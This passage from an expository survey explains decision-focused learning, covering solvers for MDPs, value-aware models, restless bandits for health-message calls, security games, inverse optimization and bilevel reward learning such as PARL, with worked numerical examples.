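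Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, use this program as the solver. Write its equations as Hy = μ. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, each corner of the feasible set corresponds to a policy that takes exactly one action in each state. Only those actions have positive entries in y. Keeping the matching columns of H gives a square matrix B, so that By = μ, and differentiating this equation gives

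dy/dθ = −B⁻¹ · (dB/dθ) · y.

For the van, a forecast of 0.2 for p leads to the full schedule, with 8.47 predicted working days. Raising the forecast by 0.01 lowers the predicted working days by about 0.06. B has one row per state, while the method of Wang and colleagues needs one row per state-action pair when it covers all pairs. With 36 states and 31 actions, B has 36 rows and their method needs 1,116.

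In this formula the policy stays the same, and only its predicted visits change. If the predictor supplies only rewards, the corners of the feasible set do not move and the gradient is zero, as for any linear program. A gradient exists here because the loss depends on the predicted visits instead of the policy's true return, which causes another problem.

### The cost of an impossible plan

The obvious loss multiplies the true rewards by the predicted occupancy and subtracts the result from the best possible return. In the table, the true p is 0.8.

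| Forecast of p | Schedule chosen | True loss | Loss from predicted visits | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | 1.28 | −5.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | Full | 1.28 | −2.71 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | Full | 1.28 | −0.34 | 1.52 |
| 0.8 | Light | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss from predicted visits is lowest when the forecast is zero, which is the least accurate forecast possible. The full schedule would earn 15 if the van never broke down, but no schedule can earn that in reality. Training on this loss would therefore push the predictor toward the most optimistic forecast.

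Zhao and colleagues correct the loss by penalizing predicted visits that could not occur under the true transitions. With H now describing those true transitions, they minimize

−r·y + ν·(Hy − μ) + ρ‖Hy − μ‖².

The vector ν holds the multipliers of the true linear program, which are the values of starting in each state under the best policy. For the van, they are 10 for working and 9 for broken. With a forecast of 0.2, the plan includes 4.58 more working days and 4.58 fewer broken days than the true transitions account for. Each working day that replaces a broken one adds 10 − 9 = 1 to the loss, so the correction adds 4.58 and the loss rises from −2.71 to 1.86. The last column of the table includes this term but not the squared penalty.

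Choosing the full schedule for one day, and acting optimally afterwards, lowers the return by 0.22. The corrected loss multiplies this by the 8.47 predicted working days, while the true loss multiplies it by the 5.81 actual ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with the squared penalty included, only an occupancy that is optimal in the true MDP can minimize the corrected loss. Calculating this loss requires the true rewards and transitions of every training example, which is much more information than a set of trajectories.

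The gradient still jumps when the policy changes. To reduce these jumps, the method solves eight smaller sets of equations, each made from random combinations of the original equations, and averages the solutions. The proof does not cover this step.

For large problems, the method also groups similar states. Each state belongs partly to several groups, with shares that add up to 1, and training adjusts the shares along with the predictor. The solver then plans over the groups, so B has one row per group. If the states are continuous, learned features replace the groups.

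### Inventory, cliffs and a balanced pole

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods with two-stage training and with the older approach of Wang and colleagues, which they implemented with a quadratic penalty.

In the inventory problem, a shop with 36 possible stock levels orders up to 30 items at a time. Decision-focused training did only modestly better than two-stage training, as the theory of well-specified models would suggest, since the simulated demand comes from the Poisson family that the model assumes and the predictor has to estimate only its mean. With 101 stock levels, the average regret was 53.8 for two-stage training, 44.5 for the older method and 39.2 with 30 groups. The standard errors were between 5 and 8, so the ranking is uncertain. Training times differed much more clearly, at almost ten hours for the older method, about 14 minutes with groups and less than four minutes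 for two-stage training.

In the cliff-walking problem, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and the weather determines where it is likely to slip. Most training examples have clear weather, but every test example has ice near the middle of the cliff. Zhao and colleagues gave these two conditions the same average weather features, so the predictor can hardly distinguish them. A cautious route therefore helps more in this test than an accurate forecast. In an earlier version of the experiment, regret was 14.8 for two-stage training, 9.5 for the older method and 7.2 to 7.9 for training with groups. The older method and training with groups both beat two-stage training in all ten runs. In the main version, the largest grouping did about as well as the older method.

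The largest gains came in CartPole, a standard test in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With 90 learned features, mean regret was about 3 for the new method, 10 for the older method and 45 for two-stage training. The new method also trained 7.5 times faster than the older one. But instead of fitting a model of the pole, the two-stage baseline learned features by imitating recorded behaviour and then kept them fixed, while the other methods continued to train them. Much of its gap with the other methods may therefore come from their additional training. Zhao and colleagues describe the linear program they used for CartPole as a heuristic, because one of its terms weights the data inconsistently.

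### Models that only need to get values right

Reinforcement-learning researchers reached a similar idea by asking what a model of the environment is for. If an agent uses the model only to compare actions, it does not need to predict the next state exactly. It needs to predict how much the next state is worth:

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′),

where P̂ is the model, P the truth and V(s′) the value of state s′. If the firm's van could go to either of two equally fast garages, a model that confused the garages would still satisfy this equation. Value-aware learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, penalizes the gap between the two sides. Grimm and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if they agree on such sums for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A smaller set allows a simpler model, but the model may then fail for a policy outside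 it. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) used implicit differentiation to train a model for the return of the agent that plans with it, and Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, consider models for rewards that may change.

*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to digital twins, which are simulators of a real system such as a patient or a factory. A doctor might simulate several treatment plans and choose the one that does best. Amad and van der Schaar prove that if a model class cannot represent the true system, there is always some reward function and set of policies for which the most accurate model in the class ranks the policies wrongly. The theorem does not establish how often this happens for the rewards people care about.

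One of their examples shows how this can happen. An action a changes the state by a − a³, but the model assumes a change of βa. If the actions in the training data are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the most accurate β is −0.35, because the cubic term dominates at the extremes. Each of the three candidate policies always takes the same action, either −0.58, 0 or 0.58. In this range the true change increases with a, but the fitted model predicts that it decreases, so the model ranks the three policies in reverse order.

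Their method starts with fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the value of each candidate policy from recorded data without simulating it. It then trains the simulator on a mixture of prediction error and a ranking loss,

1 − the average over pairs of tanh(Δ/α)·tanh(Δ̂/α),

where Δ is the estimated difference in value between two policies, Δ̂ is the difference according to the simulator, and α controls the smoothness. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the loss is low when the two differences have the same sign. Pairs of nearly equal policies count for little. The method simulates only a limited number of steps and uses the fitted estimates for the rest.

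In six simulated control problems, each with six candidate policies, the ranking loss cut the average regret of the chosen policy from 4.08 to 1.88, while the simulator's mean squared error rose by 17 percent. In a simulated cancer problem, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0 and error rose by only 2 percent. Regret also fell by about half on treatment policies not used in training, which is evidence that the simulator learned something more general than a fixed ranking.

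Fitted Q-evaluation alone had lower regret than the best simulators in three of the six control problems and higher regret in the other three. Someone who only wants a ranking may therefore not need the simulator. The simulator does let people inspect simulated trajectories and reject implausible ones, but it isn't an independent check on the ranking, because training pushed it towards the same ranking. Amad and van der Schaar also adapted a value-aware method called VaGraM, which did worse than ordinary training in all six problems. VaGraM was designed for agents that can keep collecting data, so this result is weak evidence about value-aware learning in its usual setting.

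### Whom to call

The unknown part of an MDP can also be a person's behaviour. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening, and health workers have time to phone only a few each week. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, treat each woman as a small MDP with two states, listening and not listening. A predictor estimates her transition probabilities, with and without a call, from information such as age and income. The planner then chooses which few women to call each week. This problem is called a restless bandit because a woman's state can change even when she isn't called.

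Thirty women with two states each have more than a billion possible combinations of states, so planners usually rely on an approximation called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest payment for not calling her that would make not calling as good as calling. The planner phones the women with the highest indices. If listening next week does not depend on listening this week, the index is the discount factor times how much a call raises the probability of listening. If a call raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.6 for one woman and from 0.1 to 0.4 for another, the planner should call the second. But if each of the four forecasts is off by 0.1, the predicted increases can become 0.3 and 0.1, and the planner calls the first.

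Once we know which action is best in each state, the index and the state values solve a small linear system, so implicit differentiation applies. Wang and colleagues also replace the strict choice of the women with the highest indices with a smooth version that gives each woman a probability of being called. The computation for a training step grows in proportion to the number of women. Earlier decision-focused methods were about 100 times slower and could not handle 30 people.

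Wang and colleagues tested the method on records from *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, an earlier study by Mate, Madaan and colleagues. They estimated that, with 18 calls a week among 639 women for seven weeks, two-stage training would lead to about 15 more messages heard than making no calls, which was no better than calling women at random. Decision-focused training would lead to about 50 more than making no calls. These estimates come from importance sampling with one trajectory per woman, though decision-focused training also did better in a simulator built from the same data. Of the women selected by decision-focused training, only 2.8 percent had already given birth, compared with 13 percent for two-stage training.

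*Case Study* describes a later six-week field test with 9,000 women in the programme. ARMMAN reports that decision-focused learning reduced the drop in engagement more than two-stage training did. The deployment in Sierra Leone had no such direct comparison between training methods. The field test measured how much the women engaged with the messages, which does not show whether their health improved.

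### Opponents who respond

In a security game, a defender spreads patrols over several sites, and an attacker who has watched the patrols chooses where to strike. Perrault and colleagues (2020) treated the attacker's behaviour as the unknown and trained a model of it through the defender's optimization problem. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, point out that the payoffs in the 2020 work are known and the defender learns only how the attacker reacts. The defender's problem is still an ordinary decision-focused one, in which a perfect model of the attacker leads to the best patrols.

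Handina and colleagues study the reverse case, where the payoffs are unknown. A ranger plans patrols using a forecast of where elephants are, but the poachers already know the real locations. The solver computes the patrols that would be best if the forecast were correct, accounting for how poachers would respond. The poachers then see the patrols and respond based on where the elephants really are. A forecast error therefore causes the solver to miscalculate both the value of each site and the poachers' response.

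In their example, a single patrol covers nine sites. The middle site is worth 3, two sites are worth nothing and the other six are worth 1 each. If the defender covers a site of value v with probability q, the defender loses v(1 − 2q) on average from an attack there, and the attacker gains the same amount. A forecast of 1 for every site has a squared error of 6. It leads the defender to cover all sites equally, so the attacker attacks the middle one and the defender loses 2.33. A forecast of 9 for the middle site and 0 for the rest has a squared error of 42, but it leads the defender to put more than half of the coverage on the middle site, and the defender loses at most 1.

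This resembles the driver's problem, where the less accurate forecast also led to the better decision. A perfect forecast would still be best, with a loss of 0.79, but Handina and colleagues prove that in some games a perfect forecast is not best. In one, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The first player's payoff is b − ½(a − b)², where a is the first player's number and b is the second's. The second player's best response is b = a/2 + ¼. If each player takes the other's number as given, both choose 0.5 and the first player gets 0.5. If the first player instead wrongly believes that every number below 0.75 is disastrous, they choose 0.75, the second player responds with 0.625, and the first player's payoff rises to 0.617.

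This breaks the guarantee behind two-stage training, that a perfect forecast leads to the best decision. The false forecast helps because it commits the first player to a higher number, which draws a better response from the second. The guarantee fails because the solver leaves out the first player's influence on the second. A solver that included this influence would choose 1 and get 0.719, more than the false forecast achieves. In the patrol games, the solver already accounts for the attacker's response, so a perfect forecast remains the best one, apart from ties.

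Training is difficult even then, because a small change in the patrols can make the attacker switch to another site. In the nine-site game, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so when the attacker is indifferent between two sites, the defender is too, and the defender's payoff does not jump at the switch. If the attacker and defender value the sites differently, the payoff can jump. Implicit differentiation holds the attacker's choice fixed, so its gradient does not account for the jump. Handina and colleagues therefore alternate between training on prediction error, which can move the forecast into a region where the attacker responds differently, and training on the defender's payoff within a region. After each phase, they keep the new model only if it gives the defender a higher payoff on separate validation data.

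They tested this hybrid method on the movements of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park and on passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. The table shows averages over five runs, and payoffs closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Elephants: error | Elephants: payoff | Subway: error | Subway: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.110 | −0.831 ± 0.005 | 0.409 | −13.61 ± 0.21 |
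| Two-stage, keeping the model with the best payoff | 0.118 | −0.785 ± 0.009 | 0.559 | −13.16 ± 0.36 |
| Implicit differentiation | 0.433 | −0.404 ± 0.483 | 1.104 | −12.83 ± 0.47 |
| Hybrid | 0.458 | −0.173 ± 0.013 | 0.736 | −12.58 ± 0.38 |

The hybrid method reduced the defender's loss by 79 percent for elephants but by only 8 percent for the subway. Implicit differentiation alone gave results that varied far more from run to run on the elephant data. The attackers in both tests were simulated and always knew the true state and the patrol probabilities. Real poachers would have to learn both, and their mistakes could change which forecasts are most useful to the ranger.

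## Is learning a reward the same kind of problem?

With an exact planner and a known environment, learning a reward is a linear problem of the kind in earlier sections, but the data are different. SPO+ and similar methods need the true cost vector for each training example, while people who teach a reward provide demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. Other methods can learn from these instead, but they rely on assumptions that human answers may not satisfy.

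### Plans as points in a feasible set

As in the previous section, a policy's expected return is r·y, the inner product of the reward r and the policy's occupancy measure y. If the starting states and transition probabilities are known, the achievable occupancy measures are the feasible set S, the planner is the solver, and −r is the cost vector. For a learned reward r̂,

decision loss = r·y∗(r) − r·y∗(r̂),

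where y∗(r) is the occupancy measure of the best policy under r. This is the planner's regret under the true reward.

Designers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, so the return is the dot product of the weights and the plan's feature totals. Suppose a courier robot can make deliveries and collections, and the true reward for each is 1. A delivery run makes 3 deliveries and 1 collection, so it is worth 4. A collection run makes 1 delivery and 2 collections, so it is worth 3.

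| Learned weights | Weight error | Score of delivery run | Score of collection run | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| (0.4, 1) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 16 | 7 | 0 |

The weights (5, 1) are much less accurate than (0.4, 1), but they lead to the better plan. The robot chooses the delivery run whenever the weight on deliveries is more than half the weight on collections.

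The theory for linear problems therefore applies, and the huge number of possible policies is less of an obstacle than it seems. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ policies that take one fixed action in each state, but the generalization bound of El Balghiti and colleagues depends on this number only through its logarithm, which is about 139.

The need for labels is a bigger obstacle. To correct the learned weights (0.4, 1), SPO+ calls the planner on twice those weights minus the true ones, which is (−0.2, 1). The planner returns the collection run, and the update raises the weight on deliveries and lowers the weight on collections. This is the right correction, but computing it requires the true weights, which are what we are trying to learn.

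### Learning from optimal decisions

A demonstration shows a good decision but not the reward that makes it good. If an expert chooses the delivery run, the learner can conclude only that the weight on deliveries is at least half the weight on collections. Inferring an objective from its solutions is called inverse optimization, or inverse reinforcement learning when the decisions are policies in an MDP.

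A common training loss is the suboptimality loss, the learned score of the plan the planner chooses minus that of the demonstrated plan. For the weights (0.4, 1), it is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2. The loss is convex, but setting all the weights to zero also makes it zero, because every plan then ties. Sun, Liu and Li (2023) found in *Maximum Optimality Margin* that some existing algorithms do shrink their forecasts toward zero in this way.

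Their own method requires the demonstrated decision to beat the alternatives by a margin. In a linear program, a decision is optimal if no unused option would improve it, and the method requires each unused option to be worse by at least 1. It penalizes any shortfall, and it also penalizes large weights so that the model cannot create a margin just by scaling them up. In an MDP, these conditions compare the demonstrated action in each state with taking another action once and then following the demonstrated policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 300 comparisons. Training solves a single quadratic program and never calls the planner.

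Sun and colleagues assume that each problem has a single, non-degenerate solution and that some linear model satisfies all the conditions with the full margin. They prove that, under these assumptions, the probability that the learned model's decision differs from the expert's on a new problem shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of demonstrations. If no linear model fits this well, they can bound the suboptimality loss but not the decision loss. On the 5-by-5 street grid with 1,000 examples, their method made better decisions than SPO+, least squares and random forests, even though it learned only from the best routes and the other methods learned from the cost of every street.

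LAVA and similar losses are biased toward options that are usually best but not best on average. Expert demonstrations can avoid this bias. A driver who must choose a route before knowing the day's travel times, and who knows that route B is faster on average, takes B every day, even if another route is faster on most days. The driver's choices then reflect average travel times.

Reward learning also differs in what changes between examples. A delivery firm faces new costs on the same map each day, while in reward learning the reward often stays fixed and the situation changes, along with the feasible plans. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, gave the first algorithm for this setting whose total decision loss grows only logarithmically with the number of situations T. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, bound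 this loss by a term proportional to n ln T, where n is the number of unknown weights, using a method whose computation per situation does not grow with T. If the expert's own decisions fall short of the best by a total of Δ, the bound gains a term proportional to √(Δ n ln T). In that case the loss is measured relative to the expert's decisions, so the bound does not guarantee that the learner will correct the expert's mistakes.

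The total can even stay finite. In *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, Kitaoka (2026) assumes that some set of weights, not necessarily the true one, scores every expert decision above the alternatives by at least a fixed margin. Algorithms that update only after a mistake then make a limited number of mistakes, however many situations follow. But an absence of mistakes does not mean the weights are right. A robot with weights (5, 1) would never make a mistake if it only chose between these two runs.

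Comparisons provide similar information. If a person prefers the delivery run to the collection run, the weights must satisfy the same inequality as before. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the planning program to describe all rewards under which the expert's policy is close to optimal, then add each comparison as a linear constraint. To avoid the zero reward, they pick the reward that most favours the expert over, for example, a random policy. They also allow some slack, because contradictory answers could otherwise leave only rewards that make the compared plans tie.

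This approach does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula. In simulations with 10 states, its error fell faster than that of a Bradley–Terry method as the number of comparisons grew. But the test favoured the new approach, because the simulated people always preferred the trajectory with the higher return, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for.

### Learning from ratings of single outcomes

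A rating gives the value of one plan but not of the alternatives. This is called bandit feedback. If a person rates the delivery run at 4, the weights could be (1, 1), but they could also be (0, 4), which would lead the robot to choose the collection run. If the person also rates the collection run at 3, only (1, 1) fits both ratings.

Hu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on bandit feedback, study the same problem with routes for which only the total travel time is known. They first fit an estimator f(x) of the full cost vector, so that its dot product with each recorded decision matches the recorded cost. SPO+ then uses f(x) in place of the missing true costs. This requires two assumptions:

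- Given the features, the recorded decisions do not depend on hidden factors that also affect the costs. Ratings could break this assumption if people mostly rate outcomes that annoyed them.
- The recorded decisions are varied enough to compare all the feasible ones. The grid's 70 routes span only 18 independent directions, so the data need not reveal the cost of every street.

The table shows the average excess cost with 1,600 recorded trips, as a percentage of the best policy's cost. In some rows, Hu and colleagues left two necessary terms out of a model. Two-stage training has no separate cost estimator, so only errors in the final predictor affect it.

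| Models with missing terms | Two-stage training | SPO+ with estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Final predictor | 8.34 | 0.54 |
| Cost estimator | 0.35 | 7.47 |
| Both | 8.34 | 7.41 |

Here decision-focused training can compensate for a model that is too simple only if the cost estimator is good. But someone with a good estimator could give its output directly to the solver, so the second model is mainly useful when the final predictor has to be simple. Hu and colleagues also tried correcting f(x) with the errors it makes on recorded trips. The correction helped a little when the estimator lacked terms, but it added noise.

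A system already in use can choose what to try next. Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, combine the noisy score-function gradient with one based on estimated costs. On four test problems, their method had lower average regret than standard contextual-bandit methods, though linear Thompson sampling beat it on one. They prove that the gradient shrinks toward zero if the cost model is well-specified and the decisions are varied enough, but this does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

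Where people can give either, demonstrations are usually more informative than ratings. Sakaue and colleagues point out that when a learner sees noisy values instead of optimal decisions, its total loss must grow at least in proportion to n√T in the worst case. As T rises from 100 to 10,000 situations, √T grows tenfold, while ln T doubles.

### Systematic mistakes in human answers

Random errors in people's answers tend to average out with more data, but systematic errors do not. Suppose a person chooses the collection run because nobody told them about the delivery run. A learner that assumes they considered both will infer that a collection is worth at least twice as much as a delivery. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the extreme case, such a mistake can push the learner toward the opposite of the true reward.

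In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward learning much more than the irrationality itself. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't notice a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person plans far ahead will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

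Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that for continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less likely as a weight rises, it does not become more likely again as the weight rises further.

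For a fixed set of plans, limiting the weight error also limits the decision loss, just as limiting the forecast error does in any linear problem. The totals of the robot's two runs are √5 (about 2.24) apart, so a weight error of 0.6 can cause a decision loss of at most 2.24 × 0.6, or about 1.34. Because Hong and colleagues bound the square of the weight error, halving this limit requires a model of the person with a quarter of the error.

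### Approximate planners

The proof of that ceiling assumes that the planner finds the best plan under the learned reward. If it finds only a plan within ε of the best, the same proof gives

decision loss ≤ diameter of S × weight error + ε.

The scale of the reward also matters if the robot's planner chooses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the two scores. With the true weights, the planner chooses the delivery run 73 percent of the time and loses 0.27 on average. With the weights (5, 1), the delivery run's lead is 9 instead of 1 and the average loss is only about 0.0001, so the planner does better with these weights than with the true reward.

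Reinforcement-learning agents are approximate planners, and the plans they find depend on how they explore. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study cases where a reward model works for the agent trained alongside it but fails when a new agent trains on it from scratch. This makes the planner harder to treat as a fixed part of the problem than a route solver is.

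### One reward for several environments

If the collection run now makes 4 collections instead of 2, it is worth 5 and becomes the better plan. Planning with the weights (5, 1) still selects the delivery run, for a loss of 1, while planning with (0.4, 1) selects the collection run. In the old environment, (5, 1) had the lower decision loss.

Even a reward that gives every policy the right value in one environment can favour the wrong one in another. The delivery van from the previous section earns 1.5 on a full schedule, 1 on a light one and nothing in the garage. If a full schedule causes a breakdown with probability 0.8, changing these rewards to 5.1, 1 and −5 leaves every policy's expected return the same, because the higher reward for a full schedule cancels the penalty for the garage days that follow. But if a sturdier van breaks down with probability 0.7, the higher reward outweighs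 the penalty. The altered rewards then favour the full schedule, although under the true rewards the light one is better by 0.80.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, because of such ambiguities, many standard methods cannot guarantee that a learned reward leads to the right policy under new transition probabilities or a new discount factor. Demonstrations from more than one environment can help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different environments are enough.

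Villin, Freihaut and colleagues tested this on random MDPs with 20 states in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations and measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments. When the demonstrations came from one environment, this loss was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.15 from copying the expert's behaviour. When they came from ten very different environments in turn, it was 0.03. With a more uneven set of ten, the loss fell less, from 0.24 to 0.20, though a better choice of environments reduced it to 0.13.

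Villin and colleagues also prove that part of the loss in a new environment may remain however many demonstrations are added from the training environments. This part comes from aspects of the reward that affected no decision in any of those environments.

### No true return to check against

On benchmarks, researchers tune and compare methods by their decision loss on new examples. When the reward is unknown, nobody can calculate this loss, so developers have to check something else.

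One option is the suboptimality loss on new demonstrations, but this loss can be low even when the weights lead to the wrong decision. The weights (0.4, 1) have a suboptimality loss of 0.2. Dividing them by ten reduces it to 0.02, but the robot still chooses the wrong run and loses 1. Kitaoka bounds the sum of the two losses only under the assumption that the expert's decisions are optimal.

Another option is to check whether the reward model predicts new comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, but only for pairs of trajectories drawn in the same way as the training pairs. A planner searches for the plan with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in those pairs. A reward model could rank 99 percent of ordinary pairs correctly and still overrate one unusual plan so much that an exact planner would always choose it. People could discover the error by rating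 the planner's output, if they can recognize what is wrong with it.

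## Can a reward be trained by judging the policy it produces?

Decision-focused training would judge a learned reward by the policy it leads to. This is a bilevel optimization problem, in which an outer objective depends on the solution of an inner problem:

- Outer problem: choose the reward parameters φ that maximize F(π∗).
- Inner problem: find π∗, the policy with the highest return under the learned reward r̂.

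F is a score for the policy's behaviour. If F is the true return, maximizing it is the same as minimizing the decision loss. But people usually learn a reward because they cannot calculate the true return, so they have to use some other score for F, and what the training achieves depends largely on that choice.

### The best reward for a limited agent

The idea is older than its use with human preferences. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached it through evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them other rewards to pursue, such as food. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe the resulting "optimal reward problem", in which a designer evaluates an agent's behaviour with one reward function and can build a different one into the agent.

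*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, considers agents with limited abilities, which can do better with a reward that differs from the accurate one. A perfect planner would gain nothing from such a change. The delivery van from earlier, which breaks down with probability 0.8 after a full schedule, is an example. The light schedule is better in the long run, but a planner that looks only one day ahead compares the day's earnings of 1.5 and 1 and always chooses the full schedule. If the designer lowers the reward for a full schedule by 0.72, the expected discounted cost of a breakdown, the same planner compares 0.78 with 1 and chooses the light schedule.

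Sorg and colleagues adjusted the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's lifetime. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), their method works only for agents that plan by looking ahead. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the gradient approach to agents that learn without a model of their environment.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, apply the same idea to a common practical problem. A designer may trust a simple primary reward, such as 1 for reaching a goal, but an agent that rarely reaches the goal learns little from it. The designer can add an auxiliary reward with more frequent hints, such as the distance to the goal, but the hints may be misleading. Their method, BARFI, learns how to combine the two:

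r̂(s, a) = f(s, a) + φ₁·primary(s, a) + φ₂·auxiliary(s, a),

where f is a further learned function. The inner algorithm trains a policy on r̂, and the outer objective scores that policy by the primary reward alone. If the hints lead to bad policies, training can reduce φ₂ to zero.

BARFI also learns the discount factor that the inner algorithm uses, with a penalty on high values. This favours rewards that work even for a short-sighted agent, like the 0.78 for the van. An older remedy, potential-based shaping, adds a reward term that cannot change which policy is best. Gupta and colleagues prove that this term also leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged and can make the updates noisier. In their experiments, BARFI performed well even with misleading auxiliary rewards.

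BARFI can train a reward by judging the policy it produces because the primary reward already expresses what the designer wants. If the designer also cares about damage on the way to the goal and the primary reward omits it, the outer objective will not correct the omission.

### The gradient for a single choice

Suppose an agent chooses one action, once, and maximizes its expected learned reward plus β times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Its best policy is then the softmax

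π(a) = exp(r̂(a)/β) / Σ exp(r̂(b)/β),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The smaller β is, the more often the agent chooses the action with the highest learned reward. Its average true reward is J = Σ π(a)·r(a).

Raising r̂(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a))/β and reduces the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b)/β. Multiplying each change by the action's true reward and adding the results gives the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer objective through the inner solution:

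∂J/∂r̂(a) = π(a)·(r(a) − J)/β.

An action's learned reward should therefore rise if the action is better than the policy's current average. The table shows an example with three actions and β = 0.5, where J is 0.787.

| Action | True reward | Learned reward | Probability | Accuracy training | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.320 | Raises it | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.583 | Lowers it | 0.015 |
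| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | No change | −0.152 |

The learned reward for action 2 is too high, so training for accuracy would lower it. Decision-focused training raises it slightly, because choosing action 2 more often would raise the average above 0.787. After one step of size 1, the average is 0.825 and the gradient for action 2 is negative.

Decision-focused training would not stop at the true rewards either. If the learned rewards were exactly right, J would be 0.851 and the hypergradient would still be nonzero, at 0.165, −0.038 and −0.128. Training would keep widening the gaps between the learned rewards to offset the randomness in the agent's choices, until the agent almost always chose action 1. The learned rewards would then be useless as estimates of how good each action is.

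In this small example, the learned rewards are just the policy's parameters in another form, and an ordinary policy gradient would achieve the same result. A separate reward is more useful if it must apply in new situations or if, as with the van, the inner algorithm has limits that a different reward can offset.

The formula contains the true reward of every action, but the agent can estimate the gradient from the rewards of the actions it takes, as the score-function estimator does. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) extends the calculation to many steps. It replaces r̂(a) with the long-run value of taking action a in a given state. The derivative of this value is the expected discounted sum of the reward's derivatives along the policy's future path, so it can be estimated from sampled trajectories.

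### Judging a reward by new comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs and then train a policy on it. They may repeat the cycle with the new policy's outputs. When they update the reward model, they usually treat the comparisons as fixed data, but a different reward model would have produced a different policy, and so different outputs to compare.

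Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, take this dependence into account. Let U(τ) be the outer score of a trajectory τ. The gradient of its average with respect to the reward parameters is

E[U(τ)·Σ ∇log π∗(a | s)] + E[∇U(τ)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. Chakraborty and colleagues identify two parts of this expression that the usual procedure lacks. One is ∇log π∗, which describes how a change in the reward changes the policy's actions. The other is that both averages are over trajectories from π∗ itself, the best policy under the current reward. PARL approximates π∗ with a few steps of policy-gradient training and finds ∇log π∗ by implicit differentiation.

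PARL was tested on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers compared trajectories by their true return, with occasional human-like errors. PARL needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than existing methods to solve a task.

In the human-feedback version of PARL, the outer score is the log-likelihood of the teachers' preferences. It measures how well the reward model predicts comparisons between its own policy's outputs, and improving that prediction can conflict with improving the outputs. The experiments used the true return only to simulate the teachers and evaluate the results.

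Suppose there are two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0, the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy is a softmax with β = 0.5. If the policy always chose the better action, every comparison would be between two identical outputs, and no reward model could predict the teacher's answer better than chance. Comparisons are easier to predict when the policy sometimes chooses the worse action. The expected log-likelihood is highest when the learned rewards differ by about 0.57, and the policy then chooses the better action 76 percent of the time. Fitting the reward to fixed comparisons would instead recover the true difference of 1, and the policy would choose the better action 88 percent of the time.

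PARL's good results on the robot tasks suggest that this effect was not a serious problem there. But those results come from simulations in which the researchers could check the true return afterwards.

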